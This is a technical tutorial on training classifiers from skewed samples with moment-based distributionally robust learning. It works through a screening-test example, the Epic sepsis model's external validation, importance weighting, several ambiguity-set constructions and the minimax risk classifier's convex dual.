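# Training a classifier on a skewed sample with moment-based distributionally robust learning

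## What goes wrong when the training sample is skewed

Moment-based distributionally robust learning is a method for training a classifier on a sample that does not represent the population where it will be used. The analyst describes the unknown population by setting limits on a few averages, then looks for the classifier with the best worst-case performance across the populations those limits allow. Skewed samples are common. Surveys include only the people who answer them, and a hospital's records cover only its own patients.

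A classifier is a rule $h$ that assigns a label $y$ to an input $x$, for instance "ill" or "healthy" to a set of blood values. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The classifier's risk is its expected loss under a given distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of input and label. With 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error. The same classifier can have a low risk in one population and a high risk in another, so the distribution must be specified.

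Computing a risk exactly would take the whole population. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), uses the average loss on $n$ labelled examples instead and selects the rule with the smallest average from some family $\mathcal H$:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

There is good theory behind this substitution. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give a standard bound for a finite family of rules: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds the training error by no more than

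$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\log|\mathcal H|+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

For four candidate rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 1.6 percentage points. But "true error" here means error under the training distribution, $P$, which produced the sample. The target distribution, $Q$, is the distribution of the full population. The bound rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average differs from its expectation, and the risk under $Q$ is a different expectation. A larger sample from $P$ brings the training error closer to the risk under $P$, but it doesn't change the difference between the risk under $P$ and the risk under $Q$.

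Holding out part of the data for testing does not help either, because a random split of a skewed sample gives two skewed samples. A dataset from elsewhere is a better check, but Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) warn in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that it may be skewed in the same way. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit for one study, they are probably hard to recruit for others.

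### The Epic sepsis model

A much-cited real case is a model designed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health-record software, fitted the first version on data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

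Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine and got 0.63. The model raised an alert on almost one patient in five, and an alerted patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* recounts. (A lower figure for Epic's own claim, 0.73, also circulates: Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, give it. It may come from Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, who measured 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals and had a co-author from Epic.)

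Part of the drop reflects a change in what the label means rather than a difference in patients, and no correction for a skewed sample would fix that part. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

A 2023 comparison of nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence that the patients themselves affect the model's performance. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for these hospitals. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56, while the two where sepsis was rarest both had AUCs of 0.72. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends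 on hospital factors*. Sicker patients without sepsis may be harder to tell apart from patients who have it.

Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for it at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Epic also changed the type of model, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from training on each hospital's own patients.

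### The population as a mixture

The difference between $P$ and $Q$ becomes easier to reason about once the population splits into two parts. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, attach to every case a variable $s$, equal to 1 if the case enters the sample and 0 if not, so that $P$ is the population given $s=1$. Here it is convenient to let $s=1$ mark everyone in the subpopulation that the sample represents, whether or not the sample happens to include them. Let $f$, the sampled share, be that subpopulation's fraction of the whole, and let $R$ be the distribution of everybody else. Then

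$$Q=fP+(1-f)R.$$

This is an identity and assumes nothing about how selection works. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, write the target distribution in the same way, as a sum over selected and unselected cases. Because risk is an expectation, it splits along the same line:

$$\text{risk}_Q(h)=f\,\text{risk}_P(h)+(1-f)\,\text{risk}_R(h).$$

A labelled sample gives a good estimate of the risk under $P$, and the analyst may know $f$, say from a response rate, but the risk under $R$ is unknown. The risk under $Q$ exceeds the risk under $P$ by $(1-f)(\text{risk}_R-\text{risk}_P)$, so a skewed sample does the most damage when the missing group is large and the classifier performs badly on it.

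In an invented example, $x=1$ means that a screening test came back positive and $y=1$ means that the person is ill. The sampled subpopulation is a fraction $f=0.6$ of the full population. The table gives two possibilities for the other 40%, group A and group B, and the full population that each would produce.

| Cell | $P$ | Group A | Group B | $Q_A$ | $Q_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=1$ | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
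| $x=1,\ y=0$ | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| $x=0,\ y=1$ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.380 |
| $x=0,\ y=0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| Error of "predict $x$" | 14% | 35% | 85% | 22.4% | 42.4% |

With one yes-or-no input there are four deterministic rules. The best under $P$ is "predict $x$", which labels a person ill exactly when the test is positive. It is wrong in the two middle cells, which is 14% of the time, while the rule that labels everyone healthy is wrong 46% of the time. Given a decent sample from $P$, ERM will therefore choose "predict $x$" and have a training error of about 14%.

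If the missing people look like group A, the real error is 22.4%. This is well above the error measured on the training sample, but "predict $x$" is still the best of the four rules, so the harm is false confidence in its accuracy. If they look like group B, most of them are ill despite a negative test, and the error of "predict $x$" rises to 42.4%. ERM has then chosen the wrong rule, since calling everyone ill would have an error of 36.4%.

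The sample comes from $P$, which does not depend on who was left out, so no analysis of the sample can distinguish A from B. With $f=0.6$ and nothing known about $R$, the error of "predict $x$" under $Q$ could be anywhere from 8.4%, if the rule never fails in the missing group, to 48.4%, if it always does.

### Selection on the inputs and selection related to the label

Selection bias is a difference between $P$ and $Q$ that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. The harm it does depends on what drives the selection. If, among people with the same $x$, the ill and the healthy are equally likely to enter, the mix of inputs may change, but the probability of each label given $x$ is the same in $P$ and $Q$. Statisticians call this mild case covariate shift. In the example, "predict $x$" errs under $P$ for 10% of people with a positive test and 16.7% of those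 with a negative one. Covariate shift doesn't change those two rates, so the overall error must lie between them whatever the mix of test results, which rules out both 22.4% and 42.4%.

Groups A and B introduce selection that is related to the label even after accounting for $x$. Among people with a negative test in $Q_B$, a healthy person has a 94% chance of belonging to the sampled subpopulation, and an ill person has a 16% chance.

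This can happen even when no one deliberately selects on the label. Dockès and colleagues simulate a program that predicts the size of a tumour from a scan. If researchers discard noisy scans, they select on the input alone, and the relation between scan and tumour size stays the same. But suppose patients who received a low dose of contrast agent tend to drop out of the data. The dose affects how the scan looks, so among patients with similar scans, those who remain differ in tumour size from those who left. The program then learns a relation that is wrong for the full population.

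Surveys often have both kinds of selection. Sahoo and colleagues discuss online surveys that overestimated how many Americans had taken a vaccine. People without a college education were under-represented by at least twenty percentage points, which an analyst can adjust for. People who distrust health authorities were probably under-represented too, but the surveys didn't record this distrust.

### What reweighting can repair

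The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. The analyst weights each training example by $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$, the ratio of how common its input is in the target population to how common it is in the training distribution, and minimizes the weighted average loss, so inputs that the sample under-represents count for more. If the probability of each label given $x$ is the same in $P$ and $Q$, the expected weighted loss under $P$ equals the risk under $Q$ exactly, but this condition fails in the running example. The analyst must also know the target distribution of the inputs, though unlabelled records from the full population are enough to estimate it. Finally, importance weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in the population has some chance of appearing in the sample. Dockès and colleagues note that no weighting can turn a dataset of men into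 one with the sex ratio of the general population.

Weighting by the test result $x$ moves the error estimate in the right direction but removes almost none of the bias, even if the analyst knows the exact share of positive tests in $Q_A$ (34%, against 40% under $P$). The weights are 0.85 for a positive test and 1.10 for a negative one, and the weighted error of "predict $x$" is 14.4%, while the true error is 22.4%. For $Q_B$, the weighted error is 14.7% and the true error is 42.4%. Cortes and colleagues show that weights based on both $x$ and $y$ would remove the bias completely, but estimating those weights in general requires labels from the people missing from the sample.

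Even under true covariate shift, the weights can cause problems. Kouw and Loog give an example in which the training and target inputs are normally distributed with the same mean, but the training variance is 1 and the target variance is larger. Once the target variance exceeds 2, the variance of the weights is infinite, and in practice a single example can dominate the training. Dockès and colleagues found a milder problem when they predicted smoking among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, after shifting the age distribution. Reweighting helped a linear model but hurt a more flexible one. They attribute the harm to the flexible model already fitting both young and old participants, so that the weights only added noise.

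### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust learning gives up on reconstructing $Q$. The analyst writes down a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions that plausibly contains it, and looks for the classifier whose largest risk over the set is as small as possible:

$$\min_h\ \max_{D\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

$\mathcal U$ is the ambiguity set (many papers call it an uncertainty set), and the inner maximum is the worst-case risk of $h$. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) point out in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* that ERM fits the same formula, with a set that contains only the distribution of the training examples. If $Q$ lies inside the set, a condition known as coverage, the worst-case risk is an upper limit on the error under $Q$. A larger set can cover more populations, but it can also raise this limit, and a set that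 includes every conceivable population gives a limit too high to be useful.

There are several ways to draw the boundary. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, cap how strongly selection may depend on things the data do not record, with a factor they call $\Gamma$. In the moment-based version, the analyst chooses a feature mapping $\Phi(x,y)$, a list of numerical functions of the input and the label, and constrains their expectations, which are the moments:

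$$\mathcal U=\big\{D:\ |\mathbb E_D[\Phi(x,y)]-\tau|\le\lambda\big\}.$$

The inequality applies to each moment separately. The centre $\tau$ contains the estimated moments, usually sample averages, and the radius $\lambda$ sets how far each true moment may be from its estimate. Mazuelas and colleagues mostly assume that the sample comes from the target distribution, so their radius only has to account for sampling noise. When the sample is skewed and the centre comes from it, the radius must also account for the difference between $P$ and $Q$.

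If the only moment in the running example is the share of people who are ill, its value is 0.46 under $P$, 0.436 under $Q_A$ and 0.636 under $Q_B$. A set centred at 0.46 with radius 0.05 contains $Q_A$ but not $Q_B$, and one with radius 0.18 contains both. Neither set gives a useful bound on the risk of "predict $x$", because each also contains a population in which the 46% who are ill all test negative and everyone else is healthy and tests positive. The rule is always wrong in that population, so its worst-case risk is 100%. The share of ill people doesn't limit how illness relates to the test result, so a useful bound on this rule's risk requires a moment that does.

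## Choosing which moments to constrain

The share of ill people was too weak a constraint for the running example, but the analyst is largely free to choose other functions for $\Phi$.

### Building the set from features

The condition $|\mathbb E_D[\Phi(x,y)]-\tau|\le\lambda$ limits each moment separately, so the permitted moments fill a box around $\tau$, and we can call the resulting ambiguity set a "box set".

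The usual way to build $\Phi$, which Mazuelas and colleagues describe, starts from scalar features. These are functions $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_K$ that each turn an input into one number. A scalar feature can be a measurement such as age, a threshold ("1 if the patient is over 60, otherwise 0") or an output of the last layer of a neural network. The label enters as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the case's label and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each scalar feature by each entry of that vector gives

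$$\Phi(x,y)=\big(\mathbb I\{y=1\}\Psi(x),\ \mathbb I\{y=2\}\Psi(x),\ \dots\big),\qquad \Psi(x)=(\psi_1(x),\dots,\psi_K(x)),$$

where $\mathbb I\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The number of moments is $K$ times the number of labels.

Each moment is an average over the whole population, with everyone who lacks a given label counted as zero. If the scalar feature is the constant 1, the moment is that label's share of the population. If the feature is 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else, the moment for the label "ill" is the share of the population that is both ill and over 60. If the feature is age itself, the moment is the share of ill people times their mean age, so radii that look tight can allow a wide range of mean ages. Suppose 46% of people are ill and their mean age is 60, so the moment is 27.6. A radius of 0.05 on the share and 1 on the age moment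 allows a mean age among the ill from about 52 (26.6/0.51) to about 70 (28.6/0.41).

In the running example, the two scalar features $\mathbb I\{x=1\}$ and $\mathbb I\{x=0\}$ give four moments, one for each cell of the table. Using only the constant feature gives two moments, which are the label shares.

### Too few moments and too many

Researchers often describe the inner maximum as the move of an adversary who sees the classifier and picks the worst population in the set. Each added moment constraint removes some of the adversary's options, so it can never raise the worst-case risk if the existing radii stay the same. But the set covers $Q$ only if every constrained moment of $Q$ lies within its radius, and the analyst must bound each new moment without having seen the missing people.

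The next table compares four choices of moments for the example. For each, it gives the smallest radius at which the set contains $Q_A$ or $Q_B$, the worst-case risk of "predict $x$" at that radius, and the lowest worst-case risk any rule can achieve. Rules may predict by coin flip, so this last figure never exceeds 50%.

| Moments constrained | Radius for $Q_A$ | "Predict $x$" | Best rule | Radius for $Q_B$ | "Predict $x$" | Best rule |
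|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two label shares | 0.024 | 100% | 48.4% | 0.176 | 100% | 50% |
| Four cells, one radius | 0.084 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 0.280 | 70% | 50% |
| Four cells, separate radii | up to 0.084 | 22.4% | 22.4% | up to 0.280 | 42.4% | 39.4% |
| Share of people whose test result disagrees with their condition | 0.084 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 0.284 | 42.4% | 42.4% |

With only the label shares, the best response is to ignore the test, and calling everyone healthy then has a worst-case risk of 48.4%.

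Constraining all four cells with a radius of 0.084 lowers the bound to 30.8% and makes "predict $x$" the best rule. The bound is still well above the true 22.4% because the adversary can raise both of the rule's error cells by the full 0.084, whereas in $Q_A$ they rise by only 0.024 and 0.060. $Q_B$ needs a much larger common radius, 0.28, because ill people with a negative test are so under-represented in the sample. The best rule is then a coin flip, so the four moments give no better bound than the two label shares did.

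Using separate radii for the moments fixes most of this. In practice, nobody would know the exact values used in the third row, but an analyst can often bound some moments more tightly than others. For $Q_B$, the best rule now classifies people with a positive test as ill and classifies the rest by a coin flip.

For $Q_A$, constraining a single moment, the share of people whose test disagrees with their condition, does as well as bounding each cell separately, because that share is exactly the error of "predict $x$". So the number of moments matters less than whether they vary with the classifier's loss. But this moment suits only that rule. For $Q_B$, it still leads the analyst to "predict $x$", although calling everyone ill would do better.

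Real problems usually have far more than four cells. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) gives the example of predicting a trait from three million genetic markers, each with three possible values. There are $3^{3{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs, so constraining every cell is infeasible.

Selection bias is a bigger obstacle to using many features than sampling noise, because it doesn't shrink as the sample grows and can differ from one moment to the next. The allowance needed for sampling noise grows slowly with the number of features. For 10,000 examples, two labels and features between −1 and 1, a formula from Mazuelas and colleagues gives an allowance of 0.032 with two scalar features and 0.049 with 2,000, at 95% confidence. Setting the radius for one moment too large has little effect beyond that moment, because training gives a feature with a large radius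 little or no weight. Setting it too small can leave the target population outside the uncertainty set.

### Means and covariances

The oldest sets of this kind come from inventory theory. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a seller should order if only the mean and standard deviation of demand are known, and chose the order that does best against the worst demand distribution with those moments. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) discuss the common criticism that this distribution is too pessimistic because it puts all its probability on a few values. They answer that the order quantity is what matters in practice, and that Scarf's order is also the best one for a censored Student-t distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

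So a strange worst case can still lead to a sensible decision, depending on which moments are constrained. In the running example, constraining only the label shares results in an absurd adversary's population and equally absurd advice to ignore the test.

Scarf took the two moments as known. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allowed for errors in both. Let $\xi$ be a vector of uncertain quantities with estimated mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$. Their set contains the distributions that satisfy

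$$(\mathbb E[\xi]-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mathbb E[\xi]-\mu_0)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb E[(\xi-\mu_0)(\xi-\mu_0)^\top]\preceq\gamma_2\Sigma_0 .$$

For a single variable, the first condition keeps the mean within $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ standard deviations of its estimate. The second keeps the average squared distance from $\mu_0$ to at most $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance. With several variables, the symbol $\preceq$ means that this second bound holds in every direction. For example, if a blood value has an estimated mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, setting $\gamma_1=0.04$ requires the true mean to lie between 97 and 103. Setting $\gamma_2=1.2$ limits the average squared distance from 100 to 270, compared with 225 in the sample.

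Setting $\gamma_1=0$ and $\gamma_2=1$ fixes the mean and caps the covariance at its estimate. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) treats this as the case of known moments. Delage and Ye also derived formulas for the two parameters, which are given in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022). The formulas allow only for sampling noise.

Means and covariances are averages of single variables and of products of pairs, so a box set could constrain them too, but it would let every moment reach its limit at the same time. Delage and Ye's condition on the mean instead describes an ellipsoid, in which a large shift in one variable's mean leaves less room for shifts in the others.

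A third shape is a ball in the Gelbrich distance, which compares two pairs of means and covariances. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general formula. For one variable it reduces to

$$(\mu-\mu_0)^2+(\sigma-\sigma_0)^2\le\varepsilon^2,$$

so a single radius covers errors in the mean and in the standard deviation.

All three shapes become demanding as the number of variables $d$ grows, because there are $d(d+3)/2$ first and second moments, or 5,150 for 100 variables.

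### Separate moments for each class

If $\xi$ contains only the inputs, a mean-covariance set does not constrain how they relate to the label. Giving each class its own set can address this. *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* (Li, Bao and Xing, 2025) does so for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Each class $k$ has its own mean $\mu_k$, covariance $\Sigma_k$ and parameters $\gamma_{k1}$ and $\gamma_{k2}$. For each class, training limits the worst-case probability that a case falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, with some slack that the training objective penalizes. Apart from the slack, a limit that holds in both classes also holds in the whole population, whatever the share of each class.

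Class-specific moments are a natural choice when selection depends only on the label. Under $P$, 78% of ill people test positive. If the full population had 20% ill people instead of 46%, and the test worked equally well in both, the share of people who are ill and test positive would fall from 0.36 to about 0.16. A box set would need a large radius on that moment, but the 78% would not change. In $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, however, selection also depends on the test result, and that percentage drops to 63% and 40%, so class-specific moments do not avoid the problem there.

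Li and colleagues worry that means and covariances alone allow too many unrealistic distributions, so they add a further constraint. The analyst marks out "core sets", small regions $Y_{kj}$ near the likely boundary between the classes, and requires

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_j\ \theta_{kj}\,\text{dist}(x,Y_{kj})\Big]\le 1 .$$

A larger weight $\theta_{kj}$ forces more of the class to lie close to the region $Y_{kj}$. This core-set constraint makes the ambiguity set less pessimistic and focuses training on the cases that determine the boundary. It is risky with a skewed sample. If the missing people lie far from regions that the analyst chose by looking at the sample, a strong constraint will exclude the population that the set should cover.

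### Kernel sets

Instead of listing moments one by one, the analyst can choose a kernel, a function $k(z,z')$ that measures how similar two cases $z=(x,y)$ and $z'=(x',y')$ are. A kernel generates a space $\mathcal H$ of functions, together with a norm that measures the size of each function. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the largest difference between their expectations of any function with norm at most 1:

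$$\text{MMD}(D,D')=\sup_{\|g\|_{\mathcal H}\le1}\ \mathbb E_D[g]-\mathbb E_{D'}[g].$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) uses an ambiguity set containing all distributions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the sample. This single radius bounds the moment of every function in $\mathcal H$, even if there are infinitely many. A function's expectation can differ from its sample average by up to $\varepsilon$ if its norm is 1, and by up to $5\varepsilon$ if its norm is 5.

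Choosing a kernel now replaces choosing features, and involves the same trade-off. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Diehl et al., 2020) illustrates this trade-off with numerical data. A linear kernel compares only means. With this kernel, two normal distributions with mean 0 have an MMD of zero whatever their variances, so even a set of radius zero contains both, and the classifier must be robust to any variance. The kernel $(1+z^\top z')^2$ compares means and covariances, and with radius zero it reproduces the set with known moments. With exponent $p$, the kernel compares moments up to order $p$. A Gaussian kernel distinguishes any two different distributions.

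As the extreme case, Zhu and colleagues consider the space of all bounded functions. The distance then becomes total variation, which is (up to a constant factor) the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, and their method of simplifying the training problem no longer helps.

In the running example, the simplest kernel equals 1 for two cases in the same cell and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the straight-line distance between two lists of four cell probabilities. $Q_A$ is 0.106 away from $P$, and the worst-case risk of "predict $x$" over a ball with that radius is 24.6%. The box that covers $Q_A$ with the same four moments gives a worst-case risk of 30.8%. The ball gives a lower risk because the adversary cannot push all four cells to their individual limits at once. The ball helps little with $Q_B$, which is 0.349 away from $P$, because even the best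 rule then has a worst-case risk of 48.8%.

A kernel radius is also hard to justify in plain terms. A doctor may be able to estimate how many ill people a sample could plausibly have missed, but few people have an opinion about whether the missing group moves an MMD by 0.1 or by 0.3. The scale can be easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues note that for a Gaussian kernel, a radius of 2 already includes every distribution. Because that kernel is never negative, a radius of $\sqrt2$ is enough.

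### Sets that keep the training inputs

Moment constraints restrict averages, so a set defined by them can contain populations with inputs that never occur in the sample. Suppose some of the missing people had an inconclusive test result, which nobody in the sample had. Reweighting cannot represent them because it requires overlap. The four-cell box with radius 0.084 contains populations in which up to 29% of people have an inconclusive result. The error bound on "predict $x$" stays at 30.8%, whichever label the rule gives these people, because the two cells in which it is right still hold at least 69.2% of the population. The analyst needs to specify which inputs are possible, or the adversary can choose populations with impossible ones, such as patients aged 300.

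Some methods give up this advantage. Farnia and Tse bound the moments that link inputs and label, but also require every distribution in the set to have exactly the input distribution of the training sample:

$$\mathcal V=\big\{D:\ |\mathbb E_D[\Phi(x,y)]-\tau|\le\lambda,\ \ D_x=\hat P_x\big\}.$$

Here $D_x$ is the distribution of the inputs under $D$, and $\hat P_x$ gives equal weight to each training input. They fix the input distribution for computational reasons. For a general set, finding the worst distribution can require a number of variables that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Once the input distribution is fixed, the problem reduces to minimizing an average loss over the training examples plus a penalty. Squared error then gives ordinary linear regression, logarithmic loss gives logistic regression, and 0-1 loss gives a classifier that Farnia and Tse call the maximum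 entropy machine. Mazuelas and colleagues show that a method Fathony and colleagues published in the same year uses the same kind of set.

Farnia and Tse's classifier had the lowest error, or tied for it, on four of six standard datasets. But they split each dataset at random into training and test cases, so the training and test inputs came from the same distribution. With a skewed sample, the two distributions differ. In the running example, a large sample has about 40% positive tests, compared with 34% in $Q_A$ and 30% in $Q_B$. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because $\lambda$ has no effect on the input distribution.

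Mazuelas and colleagues point out that $\mathcal V$ leaves out the true distribution even when the sampling is perfect, because a finite list of training inputs does not reproduce the distribution of a continuous quantity such as blood pressure. The worst-case risk over $\mathcal V$ is therefore not guaranteed to bound the risk in the full population. An analyst who has unlabelled records from that population can use their inputs in place of the training inputs. This removes the skew in the inputs, but a finite list still does not match a continuous distribution.

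### Combining constraints of different kinds

Means and covariances suit numerical features but are awkward for categories such as marital status. Şen and colleagues (2026) build a separate set of distributions for each kind of feature and protect the classifier against the distributions that belong to both sets. Their example classifier predicts whether credit card clients will default. The first set limits the 134 distinct first and second moments of fourteen numerical features and the label. The second divides the combinations of categorical features and label into 432 cells and keeps the cell probabilities within a given total variation distance of an estimated histogram.

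The moment set alone does not restrict what the adversary does with the categorical features, which include the clients' repayment records, the most informative part of the data. A classifier trained on that set alone levelled off at a loss about 25% above the benchmark, however many records were used to estimate the moments. The histogram alone does not restrict the numerical features. Using both sets restricts both kinds of feature without a constraint on every combination of their values, but the adversary can still change any relation between the two kinds that does not run through the label.

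The same construction can combine several data sources. Şen and colleagues cite Taşkesen and colleagues (2021), who intersected two moment sets from different populations to adapt a model to a new population. The intersection is empty if the sources' constraints conflict, for example if one fixes the mean age at 50 and another at 55. Wider radii can make the sets overlap, but the target population may still lie outside the overlap.

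## Training against the worst distribution in the set

Once the analyst has fixed the moments, their centre and their radii, training means finding the rule with the smallest worst-case risk over the resulting set. Mazuelas and colleagues call this rule a minimax risk classifier (MRC). The search covers every possible rule and, for each rule, infinitely many populations, but for a box set it reduces to minimizing a single convex function with one unknown per moment. The running example is small enough to solve without this reduction, so it comes first.

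### Solving the example by hand

Suppose the missing people look like group B, and the analyst has chosen radii just large enough to include $Q_B$. The value of each population cell can then lie in the following range.

| Cell | Centre | Radius | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=1$ | 0.36 | 0.104 | 0.256 to 0.464 |
| $x=1,\ y=0$ | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.036 to 0.044 |
| $x=0,\ y=1$ | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 to 0.38 |
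| $x=0,\ y=0$ | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.68 |

The rule should call everyone with a positive test ill, because far more of them are ill than healthy in every permitted population.

For people with a negative test, let $b$ be the probability with which the rule calls such a person ill. Write $q_{10}$ for the share of the population with $x=1$ and $y=0$, and likewise for the other cells. The error is then

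$$q_{10}+(1-b)\,q_{01}+b\,q_{00}.$$

The adversary makes $q_{11}$ as small as possible, since the rule is always right there, and $q_{10}$ as large as possible, since the rule is always wrong there. That leaves $1-0.256-0.044=0.70$ of the population with a negative test. The error is linear in how the adversary splits this 0.70, so the worst split must be one of the two extremes, $(q_{01},q_{00})=(0.38,\,0.32)$ or $(0.02,\,0.68)$. The errors are

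$$0.044+0.38(1-b)+0.32b=0.424-0.06b,$$
$$0.044+0.02(1-b)+0.68b=0.064+0.66b.$$

One falls as $b$ grows and the other rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $b=\tfrac12$. The minimax rule therefore flips a fair coin for each person with a negative test, and its worst-case risk is 39.4%. Setting $b=0$ gives "predict $x$", with a worst case of 42.4%, and setting $b=1$ predicts illness for everyone, with a worst case of 72.4%.

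No other rule can have a worst-case error below 39.4%, because the set also contains the population with cells 0.256, 0.044, 0.35 and 0.35. In that population, half of the people with a negative test are ill, and every rule is wrong at least 39.4% of the time.

The coin rule improves the worst case by only three percentage points over "predict $x$", but under the training distribution $P$, which is also in the set, it is wrong 34% of the time, compared with 14% for "predict $x$". The coin rule is the minimax rule here only because the adversary can make ill people the majority among those who test negative. If the analyst could justify a radius below 0.25, instead of 0.28, for ill people with a negative test, "predict $x$" would be the minimax rule again.

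### From a contest to a single minimization

With thousands of moments nobody can list the adversary's options like this. The general method replaces the adversary with a formula, in two steps.

Let $h(y\mid x)$ be the probability with which a rule assigns label $y$ to input $x$, so that its expected 0-1 loss on a case is $1-h(y\mid x)$. Fix the rule for now. Give each moment a weight, positive or negative, and collect the weights in a vector $\mu$. The sum $\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)$ is then a score for label $y$ at input $x$. Let $\nu$ be the largest amount by which any score exceeds the rule's probability:

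$$\nu=\max_{x,y}\big[\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-h(y\mid x)\big].$$

By this definition, $1-h(y\mid x)\le 1-\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)+\nu$ for every case. Averaging both sides over any distribution $D$ in the set gives

$$\text{risk}_D(h)\ \le\ 1-\mu\cdot\mathbb E_D[\Phi]+\nu\ \le\ 1-\tau\cdot\mu+\lambda\cdot|\mu|+\nu,$$

where $|\mu|$ contains the absolute value of each weight. The last inequality holds because each moment of $D$ is within its radius of the centre, so replacing $\mathbb E_D[\Phi]$ by $\tau$ changes the weighted sum by at most $\lambda\cdot|\mu|$.

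Every choice of $\mu$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, which can be computed without examining any individual population. By duality, the best such bound equals the worst-case risk. Mazuelas and colleagues prove this under mild conditions. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it is enough that the set isn't empty.

The second step chooses the rule, which affects the bound only through $\nu$. For a given $\mu$, we want the smallest $\nu$ for which some rule satisfies

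$$h(y\mid x)\ \ge\ \mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-\nu\qquad\text{for all }x,y.$$

The probabilities at one input add up to 1. So for any non-empty group $C$ of labels, the right-hand sides for the labels in $C$ can add up to at most 1, which rearranges to a lower limit on $\nu$. The largest of these limits is

$$\varphi(\mu)=\max_{x,\;C}\ \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-1}{|C|},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of labels in the group. A suitable rule does exist when $\nu=\varphi(\mu)$, because at each input the positive right-hand sides then add up to no more than 1. Putting $\varphi(\mu)$ in place of $\nu$ leaves a problem in $\mu$ alone:

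$$\min_{\mu}\ \ 1-\tau\cdot\mu+\varphi(\mu)+\lambda\cdot|\mu|.$$

The program's minimum value is the smallest worst-case risk that any rule can achieve. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, derived an earlier, equivalent program for finite sets of inputs, using von Neumann's theorem on when a minimum and a maximum can be swapped. The later version also covers continuous inputs.

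The term $-\tau\cdot\mu$ favours weights that give high scores to the combinations of input and label that are common at the centre. On its own, it would push the scores up without limit, but $\varphi(\mu)$ prevents this because it rises with the highest scores at any possible input, including inputs that are rare in the sample. The last term penalises reliance on moments that the analyst doesn't know well. All of these terms are convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global one.

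Given the best weights $\mu^*$, the MRC assigns labels with probabilities

$$h(y\mid x)=\frac{\big(\mu^*\cdot\Phi(x,y)-\varphi(\mu^*)\big)_+}{c_x},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $c_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every value at an input is zero, the rule picks a label uniformly at random.

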